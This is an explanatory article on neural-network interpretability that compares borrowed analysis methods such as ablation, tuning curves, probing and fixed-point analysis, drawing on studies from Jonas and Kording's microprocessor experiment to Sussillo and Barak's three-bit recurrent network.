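# Borrowed analysis methods that fit neural networks: fixed points, Fourier analysis and causal mediation

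## What it means for a borrowed method to fit a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs are right. People specify how such a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Their paper surveys interpretability, the field that tries to find out what trained networks have learned by studying how they compute their answers.

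Many methods for analyzing neural networks come from older sciences. A borrowed method is an analysis method that people developed for another kind of system and then applied to neural networks. As early as 1991, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, to the inner states of a small network that processed sentences word by word.

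Some borrowed methods have worked well on neural networks. Fixed-point analysis, from the mathematics of dynamical systems, looks for internal states in which a network would remain. Fourier analysis, from physics and signal processing, rewrites a network's numbers as a sum of waves. Causal mediation analysis, from statistics and the social sciences, measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen internal part.

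Three methods from neuroscience have a worse record. Lesion studies, which network researchers call ablation, remove a part to see what stops working. Tuning curves plot one unit's average response against some property of the input or output. Decoding, or probing, trains a separate model to predict a variable from the network's internal activity.

### Weights, activations and layers

The basic element of a network is a unit, or neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the unit's activation, which changes with the input even though the weights stay fixed after training.

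Units come in layers. If x is the vector (the list of numbers) that enters a layer, W the table of its weights, b its constants and σ the nonlinear function, then the layer's activations are

a = σ(Wx + b).

Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. In the simplest networks, each layer feeds the next, from input to output. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) calls such a network static, meaning that it is a memoryless map y = f(x) and nothing carries over from one evaluation to the next.

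### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network does carry something over. It takes its input one piece at a time, say one word after another, and keeps a vector h, the hidden state, which it updates at every step by the same rule:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)).

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and F is typically one or two layers of the kind just described, with the same weights at every step. A second function turns the hidden state into an output when one is needed. If the hidden state has n numbers, we can picture it as a point in an n-dimensional space, called the state space, and the processing of a sentence as a path through that space. A rule of this form is by definition a discrete-time dynamical system, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (January 2026) concludes from this that all the tools of dynamical systems theory become available.

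Dynamical systems theory is easiest to apply to autonomous systems, whose update rule is the same at every step, but a recurrent network normally receives new input at every step. The usual remedy is to study the network with the outside input switched off, as *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) does. Holding the input constant also works. In both cases h(t+1) depends only on h(t), and the results describe the network under that particular input.

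The other qualification concerns the word "state", which Al Mubasher and Awad use to mean the set of variables that, together with the present input, determines what happens next without needing the past history. In the LSTM (long short-term memory), a popular recurrent design, two vectors together form the state. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* acknowledges this but follows common practice in treating one of them as the main variable. This choice may well be harmless in a given case, but it is an assumption that could be checked.

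### Transformers

The transformer, the design behind current language models, drops the running hidden state. A recurrent network must compress everything it has processed into a vector of fixed size, and it must process its input in order, which makes training slow. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives these as the two limitations that the transformer removed.

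A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words: Keller and Eisenmann's example is "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". A lookup table turns each token into a vector. From then on there is one vector for each position in the text, and a stack of layers modifies all of them. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its result to what is already there. With r for the vectors that enter a layer:

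r′ = r + Attn(r)

r_next = r′ + MLP(r′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If one unrolls the equations, the vectors at any depth equal the initial vectors plus the sum of everything that the layers below have added. Barez and colleagues regard this additive form as central to the analysis of transformers, because it allows a researcher to divide a result into contributions from separate components. (Real transformers also rescale the vectors at each layer, so the division is neat only for a fixed input.)

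The attention part, Attn, consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the residual stream by three weight matrices. It takes dot products between the query at one position and the keys at others, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. It then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream. In a typical language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In another of Keller and Eisenmann's examples, attention can remove the animal associations from the vector for "bat" when "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

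The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part handles each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁r′ + b₁) + b₂, and the entries of σ(W₁r′ + b₁) are the MLP neurons. There are usually many more neurons than numbers in the residual stream at one position.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

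A recurrent network and a transformer both put a vector through a series of updates. The recurrent network applies the same function F at every step, but each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the transformer applies F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on. Depth in a transformer is therefore not equivalent to time in a recurrent network. A transformer does repeat itself in a looser sense, because it runs the whole stack again for each token it generates, though the input grows each time. Al Mubasher and Awad class transformers in use as sequence models because of this repetition.

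### The choice of basis

The same vector of activations can be written in more than one way. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1. Their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, carry the same information, because we can recover the original pair from them. If the later layers use only the sum, a researcher who plots each neuron separately will see two muddled signals, while one who plots the sum will see a clean one. A basis is the set of directions (or functions) in which we write down activations or weights. In this example, the neurons are one basis, and their sum and difference are another.

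The neuron basis is the set of coordinates in which the program happens to store the network's activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls neurons and attention heads "architectural coordinates" and features "hypotheses about variables used by the model". Single neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. This doesn't mean the neuron basis is always wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to image networks in which single units have a recognisable meaning and changing them alters what the network does. They advise treating the unit of analysis as a hypothesis like any other.

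We can tell partly from the equations where the neuron basis is meaningful. An MLP layer applies σ to each neuron separately, so the choice of basis matters there. If we ignore the rescaling, nothing distinguishes the individual coordinates of the residual stream, because we could rotate every vector in it, adjust all the surrounding matrices to match, and get the same logits.

### Shared structure and surface resemblance

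Philosophers of science have studied how mathematics moves between fields, and their work helps explain what it means for a method to fit. The discussion goes back to Paul Humphreys, who in 2002 and 2004 drew attention to what he called computational templates. These are equations and algorithms that are tractable enough to calculate with and that scientists can detach from the theory they came from, as Knuuttila and Loettgers recount in *Model templates* (2023). Many sciences use the same fairly small set of templates.

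What entitles someone to take such a template into a new field? The historian Thomas Kuhn's answer was a trained eye for resemblance, which he thought scientists could not fully put into words. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, disagrees. Most templates follow from a short list of construction assumptions, and one can often check directly whether those hold in the new case. Take the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey:

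dx/dt = (a − by)x

dy/dt = (−c + dx)y

The equations follow from four assumptions. Left alone, x grows at a rate proportional to its size, and y shrinks at a rate proportional to its own. When the two interact, y lowers the growth rate of x in proportion to y, and x counteracts the decline of y in proportion to x. None of these assumptions is specific to fish, so the equations apply to any two economic quantities that satisfy them, whether or not an economy is "like" an ecosystem.

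Humphreys uses the power law to show how borrowing a method can go wrong. In a network that follows a power law, a few members have an enormous number of connections and most have very few. One process that produces this pattern is preferential attachment, in which the probability that a newcomer links to a member is proportional to the number of links that member already has. Sidney Redner tested this assumption on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and confirmed it for papers with up to a hundred citations. Humphreys finds no conclusive evidence that preferential attachment explains the power law in the World Wide Web, although people often cite the Web as an example. Other processes also produce power laws, so two networks can have similar curves without sharing the attachment rule, which is the structure they would need to share for the borrowing to be justified.

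Much the same happened to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and influence their nearest neighbours. Physicists apply it to fluids as well as magnets, and renormalization group theory explains why the microscopic differences between them stop mattering near a phase transition. Others have used the model to study segregation in cities, with two ethnic groups in place of up and down and tolerance in place of temperature. *Model templates within and between disciplines* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2016) found that the physicists' justification does not carry over to this use. The social version has no counterpart to magnetization, nobody can show which details are safe to ignore, and the model mostly reproduces the herding built into it.

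Knuuttila and Loettgers do not accept Humphreys's picture whole. Humphreys holds that a formal template has no empirical content, that all of it lies in the mapping from symbols to things, and that a user therefore needs no knowledge of the field the template came from. On their view a template travels with concepts attached, such as "phase transition", and these suggest where to try it next. Their essay *Magnetized Memories*| 

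follows one such journey, from magnets to John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory as a network of on–off neurons. That transfer helped to found a field. Hopfield later tried network models of this kind on earthquakes, with much less to show for it.

*Model Transfer in Science*, Herfeld's survey of the debate, describes Humphreys's view that resemblance can prompt someone to try a template but cannot justify the result. This seems right whichever side one takes on the rest. The concepts that come with a template are a reason for more care, since people may keep using a word like "temperature" after a transfer even when its original justification no longer applies.

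These philosophers write mainly about models, which represent a system, whereas the borrowed methods discussed here are ways of analysing one, but the two are closely related. Humphreys observes that when the economist Richard Goodwin arrived at equations of the Lotka–Volterra form from economic assumptions, what carried over from biology was knowledge of how to solve and approximate such equations. An analysis method is knowledge of that sort. It works on anything with the right mathematical form, but it may still produce numbers and attractive plots when applied to something without that form.

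A structural condition is a property that the network or its task must have for a method's conclusions to follow. A method fits a network when the network and its task meet the method's structural conditions, or when someone can at least check whether they do. Neural networks are unusually easy to check, because researchers can inspect every weight and anyone with the program can repeat a run exactly. Researchers can check some conditions from the network's design, such as whether the same update rule applies at every step. Others hold only if training produced them, so researchers have to measure them.

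### When a method has held up

A borrowed method fits a neural network if the network satisfies the method's assumptions. Researchers can be wrong about whether it does, so the method's results matter too. A method has held up if its findings predict the outcome of new interventions, it finds nothing on a suitable control, and other groups reproduce its findings.

An intervention here means changing an activation or a weight and running the network again. It has to be one the researcher did not use to build the explanation, and the prediction has to be specific, because almost any explanation of a component implies that removing it will do some damage. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which such damage establishes, from its causal role, which is what it computes. To identify the role, a researcher has to state beforehand which quantities should change, where and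 in which direction, and which should stay the same.

A control is a case where the structure in question is absent. If a method finds the structure there anyway, the finding comes from the method and not the network. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Denis Sutter and others showing that if the mapping between a network and a proposed algorithm is allowed to be complex enough, even a network with random, untrained weights will appear to implement the algorithm. For ablation, Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with removing random components of matched size. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests an automated checker of interpretability research, shows why this comparison is needed. In an investigation of how models deal with unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

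It is not always clear whether a result has been reproduced. In another case from the same paper, a repeat of the analysis found an overlapping circuit, but a correlation originally reported as 0.66 was 0.72 in all three runs. This difference does little to undermine the circuit, but it suggests that the correlation depended on details of the evaluation. When the networks are newly trained, researchers also have to decide what should recur. Hu and colleagues describe work on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many rarely active directions. The individual directions were unstable from one training run to the next, but the subspaces they occupied recurred.

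## Where lesions, tuning curves and decoding fail

The methods of neuroscience are hard to test on a brain because nobody knows in detail how a brain computes, so nobody can check the answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried them on the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that engineers understand completely. It ran the Apple I and an early Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate and record all 3,510 of its transistors (tiny switches). In place of an animal's behaviour they used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which ran for ten seconds each without a player.

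### Three methods on a known machine

The lesion study in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each of three games still got as far as drawing its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors. It stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186.

Those 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game, though a researcher who treated the chip like a brain might well have called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Presumably a transistor mattered to only one game because the other two did not need its circuit to produce their first picture. Concluding that a part is for a game because the game fails without it requires assuming that each part has one function and that this function is among the behaviours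 tested.

Jonas and Kording next plotted tuning curves. They treated each transistor's switch from off to on as the equivalent of a neuron's spike, and plotted its recent switching rate against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with curves much like those from real neurons. The paper shows five of these transistors, and despite their tuning, none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next. A tuning curve is a correlation, and inferring a part's role from it assumes that the correlation arises because the part computes or controls the variable.

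They looked for known signals in the chip's activity as a whole, which is similar to decoding, though they did not train a decoder. They used non-negative matrix factorization, a standard technique, to compress the activity of all the transistors into six shared signals, then compared these with 25 signals known to matter inside the chip. One of the six followed the processor's clock, another followed the same clock in opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These variables are real and important, but someone who knew only this would still not know how the chip carries out an instruction or adds two numbers.

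Neuroscientists disagreed about how to interpret this. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains are highly redundant, so some circuits can take over when others fail. A processor can also run any program on the same hardware, whereas in a brain the software is the hardware. These objections are fair, and a trained neural network is closer to a brain in both respects, because its weights are its program and many of its units may do similar work. The processor therefore shows how the methods can go wrong, but we need experiments on neural networks to find out whether they go wrong there too.

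### Lesions in networks with spare parts

A lesion can miss a unit's function when other units perform it too. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model whose layers contain logic-like units that people can interpret. One unit separates function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Blanking its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which is negligible. Removing the whole direction in the layer's output that carries the distinction, whichever units contribute to it, did 148 times as much harm as removing a random direction of the same size. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

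So the model used the information but did not depend on any single unit for it. The large ratios need some care, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space often has very little effect. The location of the damage is better evidence. Damage was 4.2 times as concentrated at the relevant positions for sentence boundaries, but only 1.6 times as concentrated for function words.

Even when a function sits in one place, that place can be hard to identify. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) looked for the most important single neuron (here, one dimension inside an attention head) in each of five language models. In one model, the best neuron found by ablation did no better than a random one. In the other four, a single neuron matched or nearly matched the full head, scoring at least 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Random neurons scored between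 0.65 and 0.75. But in three of these four models, the neuron that ablation ranked first was not the most informative one.

The size of a lesion's effect also depends on how the lesion is made. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to it causes only a passing deficit. Networks can also partly compensate for a missing component, as later work on factual recall shows. The replacement value matters too. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing a unit in an image network at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero.

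### Selective units and important units

The main purpose of that paper was to compare a unit's tuning with its importance. Morcos and colleagues borrowed a measure of tuning from neuroscience, the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. An index of 0 means the unit responds equally to every class, and an index of 1 means it is active for only one class. They computed the index in three networks, then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew.

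If selective units were the important ones, removing a more selective unit should do more harm. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

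How widely this holds depends on how importance is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it often greatly reduces accuracy on a few of them. For example, removing a unit selective for beds makes a network much worse at recognising bedrooms and similar scenes. With a thousand equally common classes, removing a unit could reduce accuracy on one class to zero and lower the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

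Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, since it starts from a network that already has them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, makes this point and notes that redundancy can also mislead. They instead penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not have to learn class selectivity, and that learning it can make them worse. This seems a stronger argument than the original correlations, because the network can find another solution as it trains. However, Morcos and colleagues said they had not tested selectivity for features, such as the parts of an object.

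All of that work is from 2018 to 2020 and used image classifiers. More recently, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested language models with the contrast localizer, a brain-imaging method that finds a brain region by comparing its activity during two carefully matched tasks. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, they applied it to 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set the most responsive 1% of units to zero and, as controls, did the same to a random 1% and the least responsive 1%, and compared the damage.

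Removing the chosen units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing the control units on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least responsive units hurt performance more than removing the most responsive ones. On the tests of reasoning about beliefs, removing the "mathematics" units hurt performance more than removing the "belief" units.

This does not rule out localizers in general. An earlier study used one to find units in language models whose removal impaired linguistic tasks, and Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their sets of stories and sums were too narrow. They may also have removed the wrong kind of unit, since they ablated individual coordinates of the residual stream, which have little or no special status.

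### What untrained networks show about tuning

Another way to check a tuning result is to look for the same tuning in an untrained network with random weights. Some tuning appears only after training. Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, applied a standard brain-imaging localizer to 35 vision models. All the trained models had units selective for categories such as faces and scenes, and the untrained models did not. This selectivity is a product of training, but the units may not play the same role as the brain regions with the same labels. In the same study, they were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting how those regions respond.

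A popular modern relative of the tuning curve does much worse. A sparse autoencoder first finds directions in a layer's activations. A language model then reads text that activates a direction and writes a short description of it, and a further test scores how well the description predicts where the direction is active. Researchers have often treated high scores as evidence that the autoencoder found real features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights.

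The trained and randomised models scored similarly in many settings, and for the largest model their curves overlap. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of word vectors, with fresh noise each time a word appeared. The scores fell close to chance, so it is possible to fail the test. The trained and randomised scores are probably similar because even random weights give each word its own recognisable pattern, and "active on this word" is an easy description to get right.

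In the trained model, however, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. In the randomised models, directions responded to only one or a few words at every depth. The scores also separated the two kinds of network better in small models than in large ones. The tuning was real in both kinds of network, but no one could tell from the score whether training had produced it.

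### Readable information and used information

Decoding has a similar problem, because a probe is a trained model and may learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a recurrent language model. For comparison, they invented a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The probe can therefore succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

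A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the first could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. On a grammatical task, finding the word on which each word depends, the one-hidden-layer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was slightly negative.

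A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The control task suggests that the second layer had learned more about parts of speech than these similar scores indicate. The probe's part-of-speech accuracy exceeded its control-task accuracy by 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. The probe on the untrained layer seems to have relied more on recognising individual words.

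*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but argues that the control task does not look much like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag. The gap in accuracy between the real task and the control is probably best read as a measure of how easily the probe memorises words. Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues present them as the baseline for probes.

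Even when a probe passes every control and the information is there, the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, where chance was 50%. The probe scored 82.8% on one recurrent network and 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

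Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When training started from random word vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still nearly equal. Ravichander and colleagues then used an artificial task in which the network compared the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. They inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, so spare capacity may be part of the reason networks keep it.

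Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses a property by deleting the property and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. They studied BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their method trains a linear probe for the property, removes the directions that the probe relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe can beat guessing. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting that information from the last layer barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

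Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the harm from deletion, although so small a sample could only have revealed a strong correlation. The result for phrase boundaries is also limited, because BERT may use them in earlier layers but not in the last. In a harder version of the test, where BERT had to guess a hidden word, deleting information about phrase beginnings and endings lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively.

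The deletion method needed a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the deletions and compared the original method with newer ones. Mean projection, the simplest newer method, removes only one direction for each class. BERT predicted words with 94.12% accuracy before any deletion, and the table gives its accuracy after each one.

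| Property deleted | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical dependencies | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

With the original method, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two of the three cases. The cause was the number of deletions, which for grammatical dependencies was 779 on vectors of only 768 numbers. That many random deletions erase the whole vector, while learned directions can overlap and leave part of it intact. Mean projection passed the control in every case, which still supports the claim that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared.

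Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the experiment on phrase boundaries. That result is less exposed to the same error, because a method that deletes too much tends to find harm where there is none. The assumption that a network uses any information that can be read from it therefore looks wrong for BERT as well as for the smaller networks.

### Cases where changing units did work

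Individual units can still be meaningful, and lesions can still be useful. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Many of its units matched recognisable objects, including some that had no label in the training data. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

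Removing those four of the layer's 512 units lowered the network's accuracy at classifying scenes as ski resorts or not from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues instead kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts 77.7% of the time. For other scenes too, the top 20 units for a class typically accounted for most of the network's ability to recognise it.

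They ranked the units by the damage their removal did on the training images and measured the final effect on separate images, so the way they selected the units does not explain the result. The result also does not contradict Morcos and colleagues, because it measures importance one class at a time. But since they picked the units by damage, the experiment does not show that what a unit responds to predicts the damage from removing it.

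Their work on a network that generates images comes closer to showing that. Removing 20 units associated with trees from a generator of church scenes removed more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Turning on 20 door units added doors in sensible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. The units specifically affect doors, though other parts of the network also affect whether a door appears.

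*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, reports a similar success with vision models that learned without labels. Lesioning units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words produced separate recognition deficits. It may help that these are vision networks, since the neuron basis, at least in the scene classifier, is more meaningful than in a language model's residual stream.

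Jonas and Kording wrote that their lesions would have been easier to interpret if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation at every step. They could not run such code on their simulated chip, and it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour for which a brain uses only one kind of computation. Finding such a behaviour is fairly easy with neural networks, because a researcher can train a small network to do one thing, such as remember three bits or add two numbers, and then study how it does it.

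## Fixed points in a recurrent network that stores three bits

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, then found its fixed points to work out how it did so. The network has one input and one output for each bit. Each input is usually zero, with brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore pulses on the other two. Three bits have 2³ = 8 possible settings, so the network needs eight distinct memories.

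Training produced the mechanism. The connections between units started random, and training adjusted only the weights that produce the three outputs. Because the outputs feed back into the network, changing those weights also changed how the units affect one another.

### From a network to its fixed points

Time is continuous in these networks, so the update rule gives the rate at which the state changes. Sussillo and Barak write x for the state (not the input):

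dx/dt = F(x)

For a single unit i, the standard form of the rule is

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Jᵢₖ tanh(xₖ) + Σₖ Bᵢₖuₖ

Here J holds the weights between units, B holds the input weights, u is the input, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The three-bit network also feeds its outputs back, which adds one more term to the equation. When the input is constant, the network is an autonomous system.

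At a fixed point x*, F(x*) = 0, so a network in that state stays there. If the network returns to x* after any small push, x* is an attractor and can serve as a memory. At a saddle, small pushes shrink in some directions and grow in others. At a repeller, they grow in every direction.

Attractors are often easy to find, because one can simply run the network until it settles. Running the equations backwards finds repellers. Neither works for saddles, since nearly every path that starts close to a saddle eventually leaves it in both directions of time. Sussillo and Barak therefore defined a new quantity,

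q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. A standard minimisation program that moves downhill on q can reach a saddle as well as an attractor. The path it takes is only a search path, and the network itself would usually move differently. Since q can have many separate minima, they ran the program many times, starting from states that the network had passed through while doing its task.

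### A worked example with two variables

Their paper illustrates this with a system small enough to solve by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The second rate is zero when x₂ = x₁/2. Putting this into the first equation shows that x₁ must be 0, 1 or −1, so the fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½).

To see how the system behaves near each fixed point, we use the Jacobian F′(x), the matrix of derivatives of the two rates with respect to the two variables. Its rows are (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1). A small displacement δ from a fixed point x* changes at the rate F′(x*)δ. If δ lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, it keeps its direction and is proportional to e^(λt), so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive.

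At (1, ½) the rows become (−1, 0) and (½, −1), and both eigenvalues are −1. The same holds at (−1, −½), so both points are attractors. At the origin the rows are (0, 1) and (½, −1), and the eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0. They are (−1 ± √3)/2, or about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. States approach it along the direction (1, −1.37) and leave along (1, 0.37), towards one attractor or the other depending on which side they are on. The saddle therefore lies on the boundary between the states that end at each attractor.

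Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, a ± bi. The state then circles the fixed point at b radians per unit of time while its distance from the point grows or shrinks at the rate a. For a network that updates in steps, a fixed point satisfies F(h) = h, and a displacement shrinks when the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1.

### What the linear approximation guarantees

Using the Jacobian in place of F is an approximation, which the Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies near certain fixed points. The point has to be hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue of its Jacobian has a real part of zero. *Contraction Mapping* (2025) gives the formal statement. Let φₜ(x₀) be the state that the system reaches after time t from x₀, let A be the Jacobian at the fixed point, and place the fixed point at zero. Then, near the fixed point, there is a continuous and reversible map H such that

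H(φₜ(x₀)) = e^(At)H(x₀)

H turns each path of the nonlinear system into a path of the linear one, so a fixed point that is an attractor or a saddle in the linear approximation is also one in the nonlinear system. The theorem applies only in some neighbourhood of the point and doesn't specify its size. H may also distort distances.

All three fixed points in the example are hyperbolic. If a fixed point isn't hyperbolic, the linear approximation may not show whether it is stable. For example, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ both have a fixed point at zero with an eigenvalue of zero, so their linear approximations there are identical, but the first system returns to zero and the second moves away from it.

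Sussillo and Barak also wanted to use slow points, where F is small but not zero. Their argument starts from the Taylor expansion

F(x* + δ) = F(x*) + F′(x*)δ + ½δF″(x*)δ + …

At a slow point, δ must be large enough for the linear term to exceed F(x*), but small enough for it to exceed the quadratic term, so linearisation may work in a ring-like region around the point. The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not cover slow points, so one has to check the sizes of the terms.

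Slow points can matter even when a system has no fixed points at all. Another of their examples is

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is negative there are two fixed points, which merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive. Even then, q has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), which Sussillo and Barak call the ghost of a fixed point. The Jacobian's eigenvalues there are −2 and 0, so nearby states converge quickly on a line and then drift slowly along it. The Jacobian must have a zero eigenvalue at any minimum of q where F is not zero, because the gradient of q, F′(x)ᵀF(x), is zero there.

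### The 26 fixed points

Sussillo and Barak used input pulses to drive the three-bit network through every possible transition between memories. They picked 600 of the resulting states at random and searched for a fixed point starting from each, with the input set to zero. They found 26 distinct fixed points.

| Number of fixed points | Unstable directions | Apparent role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | Stored memories |
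| 16 | 1 | Boundaries between memories |
| 2 | 4 | None obvious |

Each of the eight attractors corresponds to one of the eight settings of the bits. Each of the 16 saddles in the middle row has 999 stable directions and one unstable one, so states from a large region approach it and then leave in one of two directions. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just off these saddles, along the unstable direction, its state moved to the attractors.

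They then tested whether the network uses a saddle when it changes a memory. They chose the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and raised the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle before it returned to the old memory, until a pulse was strong enough to move it to the new one.

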